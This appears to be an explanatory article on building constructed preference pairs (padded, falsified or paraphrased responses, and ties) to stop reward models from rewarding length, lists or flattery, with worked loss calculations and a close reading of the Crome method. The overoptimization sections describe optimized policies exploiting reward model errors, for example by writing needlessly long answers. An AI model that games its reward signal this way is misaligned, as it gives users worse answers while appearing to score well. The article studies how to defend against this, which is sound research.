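# Training reward models on deliberately corrupted or edited responses

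## What reward models learn from preference pairs, and why anyone would corrupt a response

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model that can already write fluent text, usually called the policy, learns which of its possible responses people prefer. This training involves far more responses than anyone could read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgement.

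Reward models often learn from preference comparisons to reward length, flattery or bullet points as well as quality, which makes their scores less reliable. One way to correct this is to train on deliberately corrupted or edited responses. A developer takes a response, damages it in a known way, and adds both versions to the training data with the undamaged one marked as better, so no person has to judge the new pair.

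### What a comparison teaches

A training example consists of a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone had asked who the South African president was. One language model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer won, but the label that a reward model trains on doesn't record why. The answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and any of these differences would explain the label.

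To turn such outcomes into scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices. The probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

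Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a probability of about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

an average over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a two-point lead contributes about 0.13. The same lead in the wrong direction contributes about 2.13, so the pairs that the model gets wrong move it most. Only differences count: add the same constant to every score for a prompt and no probability changes, which is why a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

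This loss doesn't refer to quality, so any feature that separates winning responses from losing ones can lower it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80 percent of winning responses are longer than their rivals, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models read). They also show that when quality and an artifact such as length are perfectly correlated, no one can tell from the comparisons which of the two determined the labels.

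Real preference data are skewed too, though less heavily than that. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which was used to train many well-performing open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had preferred it 65.5 percent of the time. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the lists helped or whether better responses happened to contain them. Depending on the prompt, a list can be a quality attribute, which makes a response better for its prompt (as factual accuracy does), or a spurious feature, which correlates with the labels without making the response better (as padding does).

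### How the preferences reach the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses somewhat more probable, with a cap on how far one update can go. In RLHF the objective is usually

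$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is meant partly to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

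Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses differences between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

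$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO needs the pairs and no scores. A misleading pattern in the pairs therefore goes straight into the policy.

### Overoptimization

Push a policy far enough towards the reward model's score and true quality stops rising, and may fall. This is overoptimization, and measuring it takes quality ratings for enormous numbers of responses, more than anyone would pay people to produce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by letting a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team trained smaller reward models on nine tenths of them, optimized policies against the small models, and tracked the gold score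 as they went. Under best-of-n it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

with $d$ as the distance from the initial policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then comes down, while the small model's own score keeps climbing. PPO gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. In this setup the KL penalty worked much like stopping early and bought no extra gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

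Random error alone would not bend the curve downwards. Suppose that a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting on the score then wastes some effort on noise, but each extra point of score still brings an expected gain in quality of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

which is smaller than one and never negative. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues put most of the decline down to responses unlike those in the training data. Their example is length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may infer that longer is always better, and no comparison corrects it at lengths that the data never reached. They had watched this happen in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

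The learned score is $\hat r = u + e$, where $u$ is true utility and $e$ is the reward model's error. Accuracy on held-out comparisons reflects the size of $e$ on responses from the old policy. Optimization favours responses with a high $\hat r$, which include both good ones (high $u$) and overrated ones (high $e$). As the policy changes, it also produces responses that were rare or absent in the annotated data, and the data put no limit on $e$ for those responses. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that good held-out accuracy does not guarantee good behaviour from the optimized policy.

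These measurements come from models of the GPT-3 generation, but the pattern also appears in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for PPO also fits DPO and related methods, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

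Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and raised the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so squaring the number of comparisons would multiply the attainable gain by about 1.4. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fits about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The paper's theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about which response is better, an assumption that constructed pairs deliberately break. In both experiments a model supplied the labels, so neither can capture the errors human annotators make when they reward a response that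 only looks good.

### One answer in three edited versions

A developer who suspects that a reward model is counting words could collect more human comparisons and hope that enough short winners turn up. It may be cheaper to manufacture the missing evidence. Take the prompt "How long does sunlight take to reach Earth?" and a one-sentence answer:

| Version | Response | Label against the original |
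|---|---|---|
| Original | About eight minutes, because the Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away. | |
| Padded | Sunlight takes a certain amount of time to reach Earth. That time is about eight minutes, because the Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away, and light needs time to cover such a distance. | Worse |
| False fact | About eighty minutes, because the Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away. | Worse |
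| Paraphrase | Sunlight needs around eight minutes to cover the roughly 150 million kilometres from the Sun. | Tie |

Each edited version forms a constructed pair with the original, meaning two responses to the same prompt with a label determined by how the pair was made. The padded and false versions are corrupted negatives, which are responses made worse on purpose and labeled as the losers of their pairs. The padded version gives the reward model an example in which the longer response loses. The false version differs from the original by one letter, so length, tone and layout barely help the model tell the two apart. The paraphrase changes much of the wording but not the quality, so it forms a tie pair with the original. Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie, but a developer can count one as half a win for each response. If $\Delta$ is the difference in scores, the loss becomes $-\tfrac12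 \log \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$, which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

Whoever changes "eight" to "eighty" in a response already knows which version is false, so nobody has to compare the two. The edits are usually made by another language model, the editor model, which is instructed to pad, falsify or paraphrase the response.

When a pair is made by corrupting a response, its label rests on assumptions rather than an annotator's judgment. One is that the original is sound. If it already contained an error, an edit meant to falsify it might correct it instead. Another is that the edit does only what the instruction asked, so padding must not add a useful detail. Some designers state such assumptions explicitly. Liu, Xiong and colleagues build pairs by borrowing responses from other prompts. They let a prompt's own response win even if annotators had originally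 rejected it, on the assumption that a response a language model wrote for that prompt is still acceptable.

Labelling the edited response as worse also assumes that people would agree. They almost certainly would if the edit introduced a wrong travel time, but they may not if it only changed the style. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements on 100 edited pairs for each of several features, and found that reward models strongly favoured responses reformatted as lists. But the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs. People mostly liked the lists too, so a rule that always marks the list as the loser would train the reward model against human preferences.

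### From film reviews to reward models

The method began in text classification, with film reviews labelled by sentiment. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers 65 cents per review to reverse the sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One edit turned a film's "worst" scene into its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

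A small neural network trained on about 1,700 original reviews classified 79.3 percent of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7 percent of rewritten ones, which is close to chance. After training on originals and rewrites together, it reached 92.0 percent on rewritten reviews and about 82 percent on originals. The larger training set does not explain the gain, because doubling the number of original reviews without adding rewrites gave only 59.6 percent accuracy on rewritten reviews. Simpler classifiers had treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of dislike. The editors did not change such words, so they appeared under both labels and no longer predicted either.

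When trained only on the original reviews, BERT, a larger model with broad pretraining, dropped only from 87.4 percent accuracy on the originals to 82.2 percent on the rewritten reviews. Pretraining evidently removes some of the problem but not all of it. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had up to 27 billion parameters and still favored padding and jargon more than people did. By then, researchers had automated the editing. *AutoCAD* (2022) generated counterfactual texts for classifiers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to write theirs for reward models.

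Whoever writes the instructions for an editor model has to decide beforehand which types of edits to apply, and this set is the perturbation family. How far the method can go depends on which exploits the resulting preference pairs remove and which ones their designers cannot foresee. Padding is easy to foresee because people have complained about wordy chatbots for years. But *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and few designers would have thought to include needless apologies among their edits.

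## How added pairs change what the reward model learns

Whether an edit targets padding or needless apologies, it works by adding comparisons in which the spurious feature doesn't predict which response is better. Ordinary preference data may contain few or no such comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a simple example in which every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always chooses the large one for its size. A reward model can reach zero training error using colour alone, and more comparisons of the same two boxes would not change that. The paper's remedy is to collect the annotator's reasons as well. Painting the large box blue would also work, because colour could then no longer explain the preference, and a constructed pair does the equivalent for text.

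### What ordinary comparisons leave undecided

Liu and colleagues, in *RRM*, draw the problem as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one quantity influences another:

$$X, Y_1, Y_2 \to S \to C, \qquad\qquad Y_1, Y_2 \to A \overset{?}{\to} C.$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the responses, and $C$ is the annotator's choice. $S$ measures how much better one response serves the prompt than the other does. $A$ covers whatever depends only on the two responses, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. The question mark represents two competing hypotheses, that annotators ignore $A$ or that it influences them. Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary training data cannot always distinguish the two.

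The proof is a single case. Suppose that the probability of choosing the first response is $\sigma(bS + c)$, so annotators really do ignore artifacts, and that $A$ is perfectly correlated with $S$, so that $A = gS + h$ with $g > 0$. Then for any number $a$,

$$bS + c = (b - ag)\,S + a\,A + (c - ah).$$

Every value of $a$ gives the same predicted probability for every pair, and therefore the same loss. More data of this kind can't distinguish a reward model with $a = 0$, which scores responses by quality, from one with a large $a$, which scores them mostly by length. The difference appears only when a policy starts to write long, poor responses, which the model with the large $a$ overrates.

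In this graph, something is an artifact only if its value never depends on the prompt. List formatting helps with some prompts and not with others, so it falls partly under $S$.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues trained on, the chosen response was longer only about 60 percent of the time. With that many exceptions, comparisons can in principle separate length from quality. With unlimited data, the weight on length would fall to zero if the reward model measured quality without error and its formula matched how annotators choose.

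Real reward models measure quality imperfectly. Suppose the better response always wins and is the longer one in 80 percent of pairs, but the model can detect the difference in quality in only half of the pairs. In the other half, length is its only clue, and guessing that the longer response is better is right 80 percent of the time. Adding more comparisons of the same kind only helps the model estimate that 80 percent more precisely.

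*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this reliance persists, for DPO with a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. The first is a difference in averages. If winners are longer on average, length predicts the winner directly. The second, called leakage, happens when a spurious feature tends to accompany a quality attribute and inherits some of its predictive value. For example, if accurate answers also tend to cite sources, the citations get part of the credit for the accuracy. Both depend only on the distribution the comparisons come from, so a larger sample doesn't help.

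The order in which a network learns things makes matters worse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which concerns classifiers and not reward models, gives a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature first:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious feature and the real one, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the right label. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the spurious feature has to be about 1.7 times as strong. Length may well pass that test against factual accuracy, since counting words is easy and checking facts is not. During this early phase the expected loss on examples where the feature misleads stays above $\log 2$, the loss of a coin toss. Liu and colleagues found that a single pass over the data worked best for their reward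 models, which may leave little time for a late correction.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's expertise can influence both which texts they compare and which they prefer. If experts ask technical questions and like terse answers, the data will link technical content to brevity even though neither causes the other. Causal inference from observed preferences assumes there are no such hidden traits, but ordinary data collection doesn't guarantee this.

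An edit avoids that problem because the developer, not the user, decides what differs between the two responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a model can recover the part of a response's representation that determines the reward, up to a reversible re-encoding, if the data come from several environments that differ only in how they generate the spurious features. Preference data don't ordinarily include such environments, but a set of edits that changed length but not quality would approximate one.

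### Negatives and ties in numbers

The effect of adding pairs is easiest to calculate for a reward model that sees only which of two responses is longer. It gives the longer one a bonus of $w$, so its predicted probability that the longer response wins is $\sigma(w)$. If the longer response wins in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(w) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-w).$$

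The derivative with respect to $w$ is $\sigma(w) - p$, so training settles at

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $N$ pairs and $p = 0.8$, the weight is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, which corresponds to four-to-one odds in favor of the longer response.

If the developer adds $N$ corrupted negatives, all made by padding, the longer response loses every added comparison. It then wins $0.8N$ of the $2N$ total comparisons, so $p = 0.4$ and $w = -0.41$. The model used to score longer responses higher, but now it scores shorter ones higher, even when the extra length contains the substance of the answer. Adding only $0.6N$ negatives would have brought the weight to zero. If the developer adds $N$ tie pairs instead, each counts as half a win for the longer response, so its share of wins is $1.3/2 = 0.65$ and the weight is $0.62$.

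| Added to the $N$ original pairs | Share won by the longer response | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| $0.3N$ padded negatives | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| $0.6N$ padded negatives | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| $N$ padded negatives | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| $N$ ties | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| $3N$ ties | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| $10N$ ties | 0.53 | 0.11 |

With $kN$ added corrupted negatives, the weight is $\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2+k}$, which keeps falling as $k$ grows and reverses the preference once $k > 0.6$. With $tN$ added ties, the weight is $\ln\frac{0.8+0.5t}{0.2+0.5t}$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows but stays positive, so ties weaken the preference without reversing it.

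The right number of negatives depends on how skewed the original data were, because bringing the length weight to zero takes $(2p-1)N$ of them. In Liu and colleagues' collection, where the longer response wins 60 percent of the time, that is $0.2N$. Adding $0.6N$, the right number at 80 percent, would push the weight to $-0.51$. Reward models usually train on a mixture of datasets, so one proportion of negatives is unlikely to suit all of them.

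*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) sets the proportion by formula. It takes pairs with the same content but different styles, labels all of them against the style that the real comparisons favour, and weights them so that the average style difference over the whole training set is zero at the start. This is the calibrated version of the $0.6N$ row. It corrects the difference in averages but not the leakage, and relies on a limited training budget to keep the policy near its starting point, where leakage matters less.

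A reward model that uses only length predicts 80 percent of the original comparisons correctly with any positive weight on length, and 50 percent with a weight of zero. A developer who removes the cue loses accuracy on familiar responses but gains protection against a policy that would otherwise learn to write at length. So a small drop in accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original data doesn't by itself show that the added pairs did harm.

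Ties reduce the length weight more when the model can also represent quality. Suppose the model has a weight $w_q$ for being better and a weight $w_\ell$ for being longer, and that one response in each original pair is both better and longer and wins 80 percent of the time. Fitting these pairs requires $w_q + w_\ell = 1.39$ but does not determine how that total is divided, as in Proposition 3.1. In a tie pair with equal quality and unequal length, the score gap is $w_\ell$, and the tie loss is smallest when that gap is zero. Setting $w_q = 1.39$ and $w_\ell = 0$ satisfies both requirements, and a single tie is enough if training finds the exact minimum. In the length-only model, lowering the length weight worsened the fit to the original pairs because only length could account for the 80 percent. How much a tie lowers the length weight therefore depends on whether the model has a better explanation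 of the original labels than length.

Padded negatives, by contrast, can give this two-weight model a loss with no minimum at finite weights. If padding leaves quality unchanged and the shorter response always gets the preferred label, the loss keeps falling as $w_\ell$ drops below zero and $w_q$ rises to keep their sum at 1.39. The final weights then depend on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large weights.

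### Putting both kinds of pair into one loss

A developer can train on strict preferences and ties together. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this in a method called Crome, which edits one quality attribute of a response at a time and makes ties by showing two responses under an unrelated question. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \left(-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\Delta_{12}) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\Delta_{12})\right).$$

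$\Delta_{wl}$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and the first sum runs over both the original human comparisons and the quality edits. $\Delta_{12}$ is the score difference within a tie pair. (The printed formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward unequal scores, but the surrounding text makes clear that the aim is to penalize them.) The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much a tie counts relative to a preference, and Srivastava and colleagues set it to 1. Doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect on this loss as including every tie twice, so in the table above $N$ ties with $\lambda = 3$ would also give a weight of 0.30.

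The tie term is smallest at equal scores because its two halves pull in opposite directions. Raising $\Delta_{12}$ lowers the first half and raises the second. The derivative of the sum is

$$\tfrac12\big(\sigma(\Delta_{12}) - \sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big) = \tfrac12 \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{12}}{2}\right),$$

which is zero only at $\Delta_{12} = 0$, where the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The slope has the same sign as the gap, so a training step always narrows it. A corrupted negative has a slope of a different shape. Suppose that a reward model scores a padded response against its original, and compare what happens when the developer labels the pair as a tie or labels the padded version as the loser:

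| Padded response's lead over the original | Effect of a tie label | Effect of a "worse" label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points ahead | Narrows the gap, strength 0.38 | Lowers the padded response, strength 0.88 |
| Level | None | Lowers the padded response, strength 0.50 |
| 2 points behind | Narrows the gap, strength 0.38 | Lowers the padded response, strength 0.12 |

The push from a tie label never exceeds 0.5, however large the gap, and it corrects an overshoot in either direction. A "worse" label corrects a strong bias faster, but it keeps pushing after the bias is gone. That is appropriate for a false fact, which should lower the score, but riskier for a stylistic change that people may not mind.

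Because a tie has no effect on a model that already scores the two responses equally, many ties in a large collection are wasted. Moya and colleagues calculate, for their simplified policy, how much adding one tie would change the total reliance on spurious features. This effect is the product of the $\tanh$ term above and a factor that measures whether the resulting change in the weights, after training has readjusted the weights on the quality attributes, opposes the existing reliance. The two factors can have opposite signs, in which case adding a valid tie increases the reliance it was meant to reduce.

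Calculating the second factor takes a lot of computation and requires knowing what the spurious features are. Moya and colleagues show that if the differences between tied responses follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie with score gap $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a developer can simply keep the ties with the largest gaps. In their experiments, on models from log-linear policies to language models, ties chosen this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly picked ties. Liu and colleagues had already used a rougher filter, discarding a tie when the win probability predicted by their first reward model was within 0.2 of one half.

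### A guarantee for ideal edits

These calculations all assume that the developer knows which spurious feature to edit. Srivastava and colleagues make the bolder claim that editing quality attributes alone can protect a reward model from spurious features nobody has listed. The 2025 version of their paper includes a theorem to support this.

The theorem describes each response by $k$ quality attributes and $\ell$ spurious features, and every one of them is either present ($+1$) or absent ($-1$). The true reward depends only on the quality attributes, taken singly or in pairs:

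$$R^* = \sum_i \theta_i C_i + \sum_{i \neq i'} \theta_{i,i'}\, C_i C_{i'},$$

and only a few of the coefficients differ from zero. The learned reward may use all of these terms and also the spurious features $S_j$, their products with each other, and mixed products such as $C_i S_j$. Each edited pair comes from flipping one randomly chosen quality attribute while everything else stays as it was.

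When the two scores in such a pair are subtracted, every term that the edit left alone cancels. The spurious features cancel, and so do their products with each other, while a mixed product survives if its quality attribute is the one that flipped. The learner then solves a regression: among all sets of weights that exactly reproduce the true differences in reward, it picks the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This is a standard technique for finding solutions with few nonzero weights. It works well here because an edit flips only one attribute in $k$, so two different terms seldom change together and the regression can tell them apart. With $m$ edited pairs, the error in the recovered weights is at most of the order of

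$$\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac1k + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right).$$

$\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true coefficients left after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to $k$. If none are left, recovery is exact. The number of spurious features appears only inside a logarithm, so with ten quality attributes, going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 multiplies the square root by only about 1.4. If this carried over to real reward models, a designer would hardly need to worry about how many shortcuts exist.

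### How far the guarantee reaches

The Boolean attributes and the quadratic reward are probably the least troubling of the assumptions. Accuracy and length both come in degrees, but a richer description would mostly complicate the algebra. Srivastava and colleagues say that the proof could extend to interactions among more than two attributes, with more complicated algebra.

The constants are a bigger problem. The proof sets aside fewer than $k/80$ coefficients, where $k$ is the number of quality attributes, so it needs more than 80 attributes to set aside even one. Crome asks a language model for five per prompt. At $k = 5$, the first term of the bound alone is about 4.5 times the sum of the absolute values of all the true coefficients. A reward model that scored every response zero would have a smaller error, so the bound guarantees nothing for the method as Srivastava and colleagues ran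 it.

The regression is also trained on more information than a reward model, because its targets are the exact differences in true reward. A preference label records only which response is better, so it cannot show whether a false date lowers the reward more than a muddled paragraph does.

Even with perfect targets, the regression rule would keep the reward model from rewarding length, not the edits. Length is identical within every ideal pair, so a reward model could put any weight on it and still fit those pairs perfectly. In the two-weight model above, for example, inserting a false fact without changing the length makes the score gap equal to $w_q$, whatever the value of $w_\ell$. The regression rule sets the length weight to zero because that minimizes the sum of absolute values. Gradient descent on a large neural network follows no such rule, and the combined loss also includes the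 original human comparisons, in which longer responses tend to win. Constraining $w_\ell$ requires ties, or negatives in which length also changes. The theorem omits ties, but Crome relies on them in practice. Adding them to the quality edits raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by about two points.

The assumption that most clearly fails is that a change in quality never causes a change in a spurious feature. Completeness is a counterexample, because adding missing facts to an answer makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues concede that changing a quality attribute can change spurious features and vice versa, and that the features affected this way are very hard to separate.

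The paper's worked example shows edits changing more than the attribute they target. The prompt asks for a table with two potential causes of global warming. When told to make the preferred response less clear and preserve everything else, the editor model deleted the sentence about gases trapping heat and the example about cleared forests. This made the response less clear, but also shorter and less complete. When told to make the rejected response more accurate, the editor model added explanations of the greenhouse effect and of how dark surfaces absorb sunlight, so the better version is also longer. Both edits passed the paper's verification step.

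The longer response wins in both pairs. If a developer added $N$ pairs like these to the $N$ original ones in the length-only model, the longer response would win 90 percent of the time and the weight on length would rise from 1.39 to 2.20. Quality and length would be perfectly correlated within the new pairs, as in Proposition 3.1, even though the pairs were meant to avoid this problem. Edits that reduce conciseness have the opposite effect, so the net effect depends on the mix of edits.

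Srivastava and colleagues use their ties to counter this. Two versions of the global-warming table, shown under a question about something else, are equally useless as answers, and labeling them a tie teaches the model to ignore whatever differs between them, including length. This fix is sensible, but no theorem covers it. The ICLR version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) omits the recovery theorem and its proof, and lists formal guarantees of invariance to spurious features as future work.

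## From a response to a labelled pair

Crome has no formal guarantee, so its value depends on the quality of the pairs that Srivastava and colleagues produce with it. A developer picks a response and an edit, has the editor model make the edit, checks the result, throws out pairs that would teach the reward model little, and mixes the rest with existing preference data. The paper prints every edit for the question about two potential causes of global warming, so readers can follow that question through these steps.

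### Picking the response and the edit

Crome takes its responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, although Srivastava and colleagues call the preferences human. For each pair, the editor model degrades the chosen response and improves the rejected one. Both edits have a good chance of working because a chosen response usually has some quality to lose and a rejected one has room to improve.

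The chosen response can contain scientific errors, though. The one about global warming states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, but it usually reflects more because forests are dark. The label may still be correct, since a degraded copy can be worse than this answer.

To decide what to edit, Crome gives a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question and both responses, and asks for five attributes that don't overlap, with weights that add up to 1. For the global warming question, these were accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). The training loss doesn't use the weights, so an edit to conciseness counts as much as an edit to accuracy.

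Another prompt has the model list what would raise or lower each attribute in practice. One item listed as lowering clarity is a reference to a table that the reader can't see. The model also listed omitting essential details as something that raises conciseness. An editor model that follows this entry could remove something the reader needs, and the pair would then label the worse answer as the better one.

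The attributes also depend on which model the developer asks. Srivastava and colleagues compared lists from Gemini with lists from Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, on 50 questions. According to two judge models, 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes matched on average. When the team replaced the lists with five fixed surface features (emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice), accuracy on RewardBench fell substantially. This favours quality attributes chosen for each prompt, although the replacement features were both superficial and the same for every prompt, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

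### Making the edit and checking it

The editor model receives the question, the response and the list of things that affect the chosen attribute. It is instructed to change that attribute significantly, preserve everything else, and write out its reasoning before the new response. With five attributes and two responses, each original pair yields ten edited responses.

The edits range from subtle to obvious. To lower accuracy in the global warming answer, the editor model wrote that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter and that the problem has one major cause. To lower completeness, it emptied the description column, which almost any reward model should detect. To worsen the formatting, it turned the table into prose.

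In a further prompt, a model compares the original with the edited version and judges the edit as a pass or fail. An edit passes only if the target attribute has changed noticeably and nothing else has. Nine of the ten global warming edits passed. The edit that failed made the rejected response more concise but dropped the header row of the table the user had asked for.

The check missed other problems. To make the chosen response less concise, the editor model added a greeting, some repetition and an explanation that sunlight "is reflected back" once the trees are gone. That explanation contradicts the sentence just before it, which says that cleared land reflects less. The edited version is still worse, so the label is right, but a reward model could learn from this pair to penalize contradictions without learning anything about padding.

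Srivastava and colleagues also examined the edited pairs as a group. The difference in length between winner and loser clustered more tightly around zero than in the original data, and a judge model detected no rise in flattery among the upgraded responses. These aggregate checks help rule out a systematic skew, but they can't show how many individual labels are wrong.

Editing responses is fairly cheap. Srivastava and colleagues put the cost of 600,000 edited responses at about $120, compared with $300 for a 15-hour training run on eight GPUs.

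### Keeping the pairs that the reward model gets wrong

In addition to the ten edits, Crome makes about ten tie pairs for each original pair. This expands the dataset to 21 times its original size, or roughly 1.26 million pairs. Verification and a filter then reduce it to 3.5 times the original size, or about 210,000 pairs, so about one new pair in eight remains.

The filter uses a baseline reward model trained on the original data alone. Let $q$ be the probability that this model gives to the labelled winner of an edited pair. Crome keeps the pair if

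$$1 - q > 0.2,$$

which means that it drops every pair where the baseline already favours the right response with at least 80 percent confidence. For ties, Crome uses the same cut-off as Liu and colleagues.

Besides saving computation, the filter tends to counteract the baseline's biases, even those nobody has noticed. Suppose the baseline favours long answers. It will rank a pair correctly when the degraded version is shorter, as with the emptied table, and the filter will tend to drop that pair. When the degraded version is longer, as with the padded answer, the baseline is more likely to be wrong and the pair stays. The longer answer is therefore more often the worse one in the surviving pairs, which should offset some of the skew that arises when upgrading an answer also lengthens it.

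Unfortunately, the same rule also collects failed edits. If an edit changes nothing that matters, the two versions are equally good and $q$ is close to 0.5, so the pair passes the filter. If an edit meant to do damage improves the response by accident, an accurate baseline will prefer the edited version. It then disagrees with the label, and the pair passes again. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong labels before filtering, and let $k_w$ and $k_c$ be the shares of wrongly and correctly labelled pairs that the filter keeps. The share of wrong labels afterwards is

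$$\frac{\varepsilon k_w}{\varepsilon k_w + (1-\varepsilon)k_c}.$$

Suppose that 5 percent of labels are wrong and that the filter keeps 90 percent of those pairs but only 30 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels then make up about 14 percent of what remains. A better baseline makes the problem worse because fewer valid pairs remain. If the baseline is confidently right on all but 10 percent of the correctly labelled pairs, the share of wrong labels rises to 32 percent.

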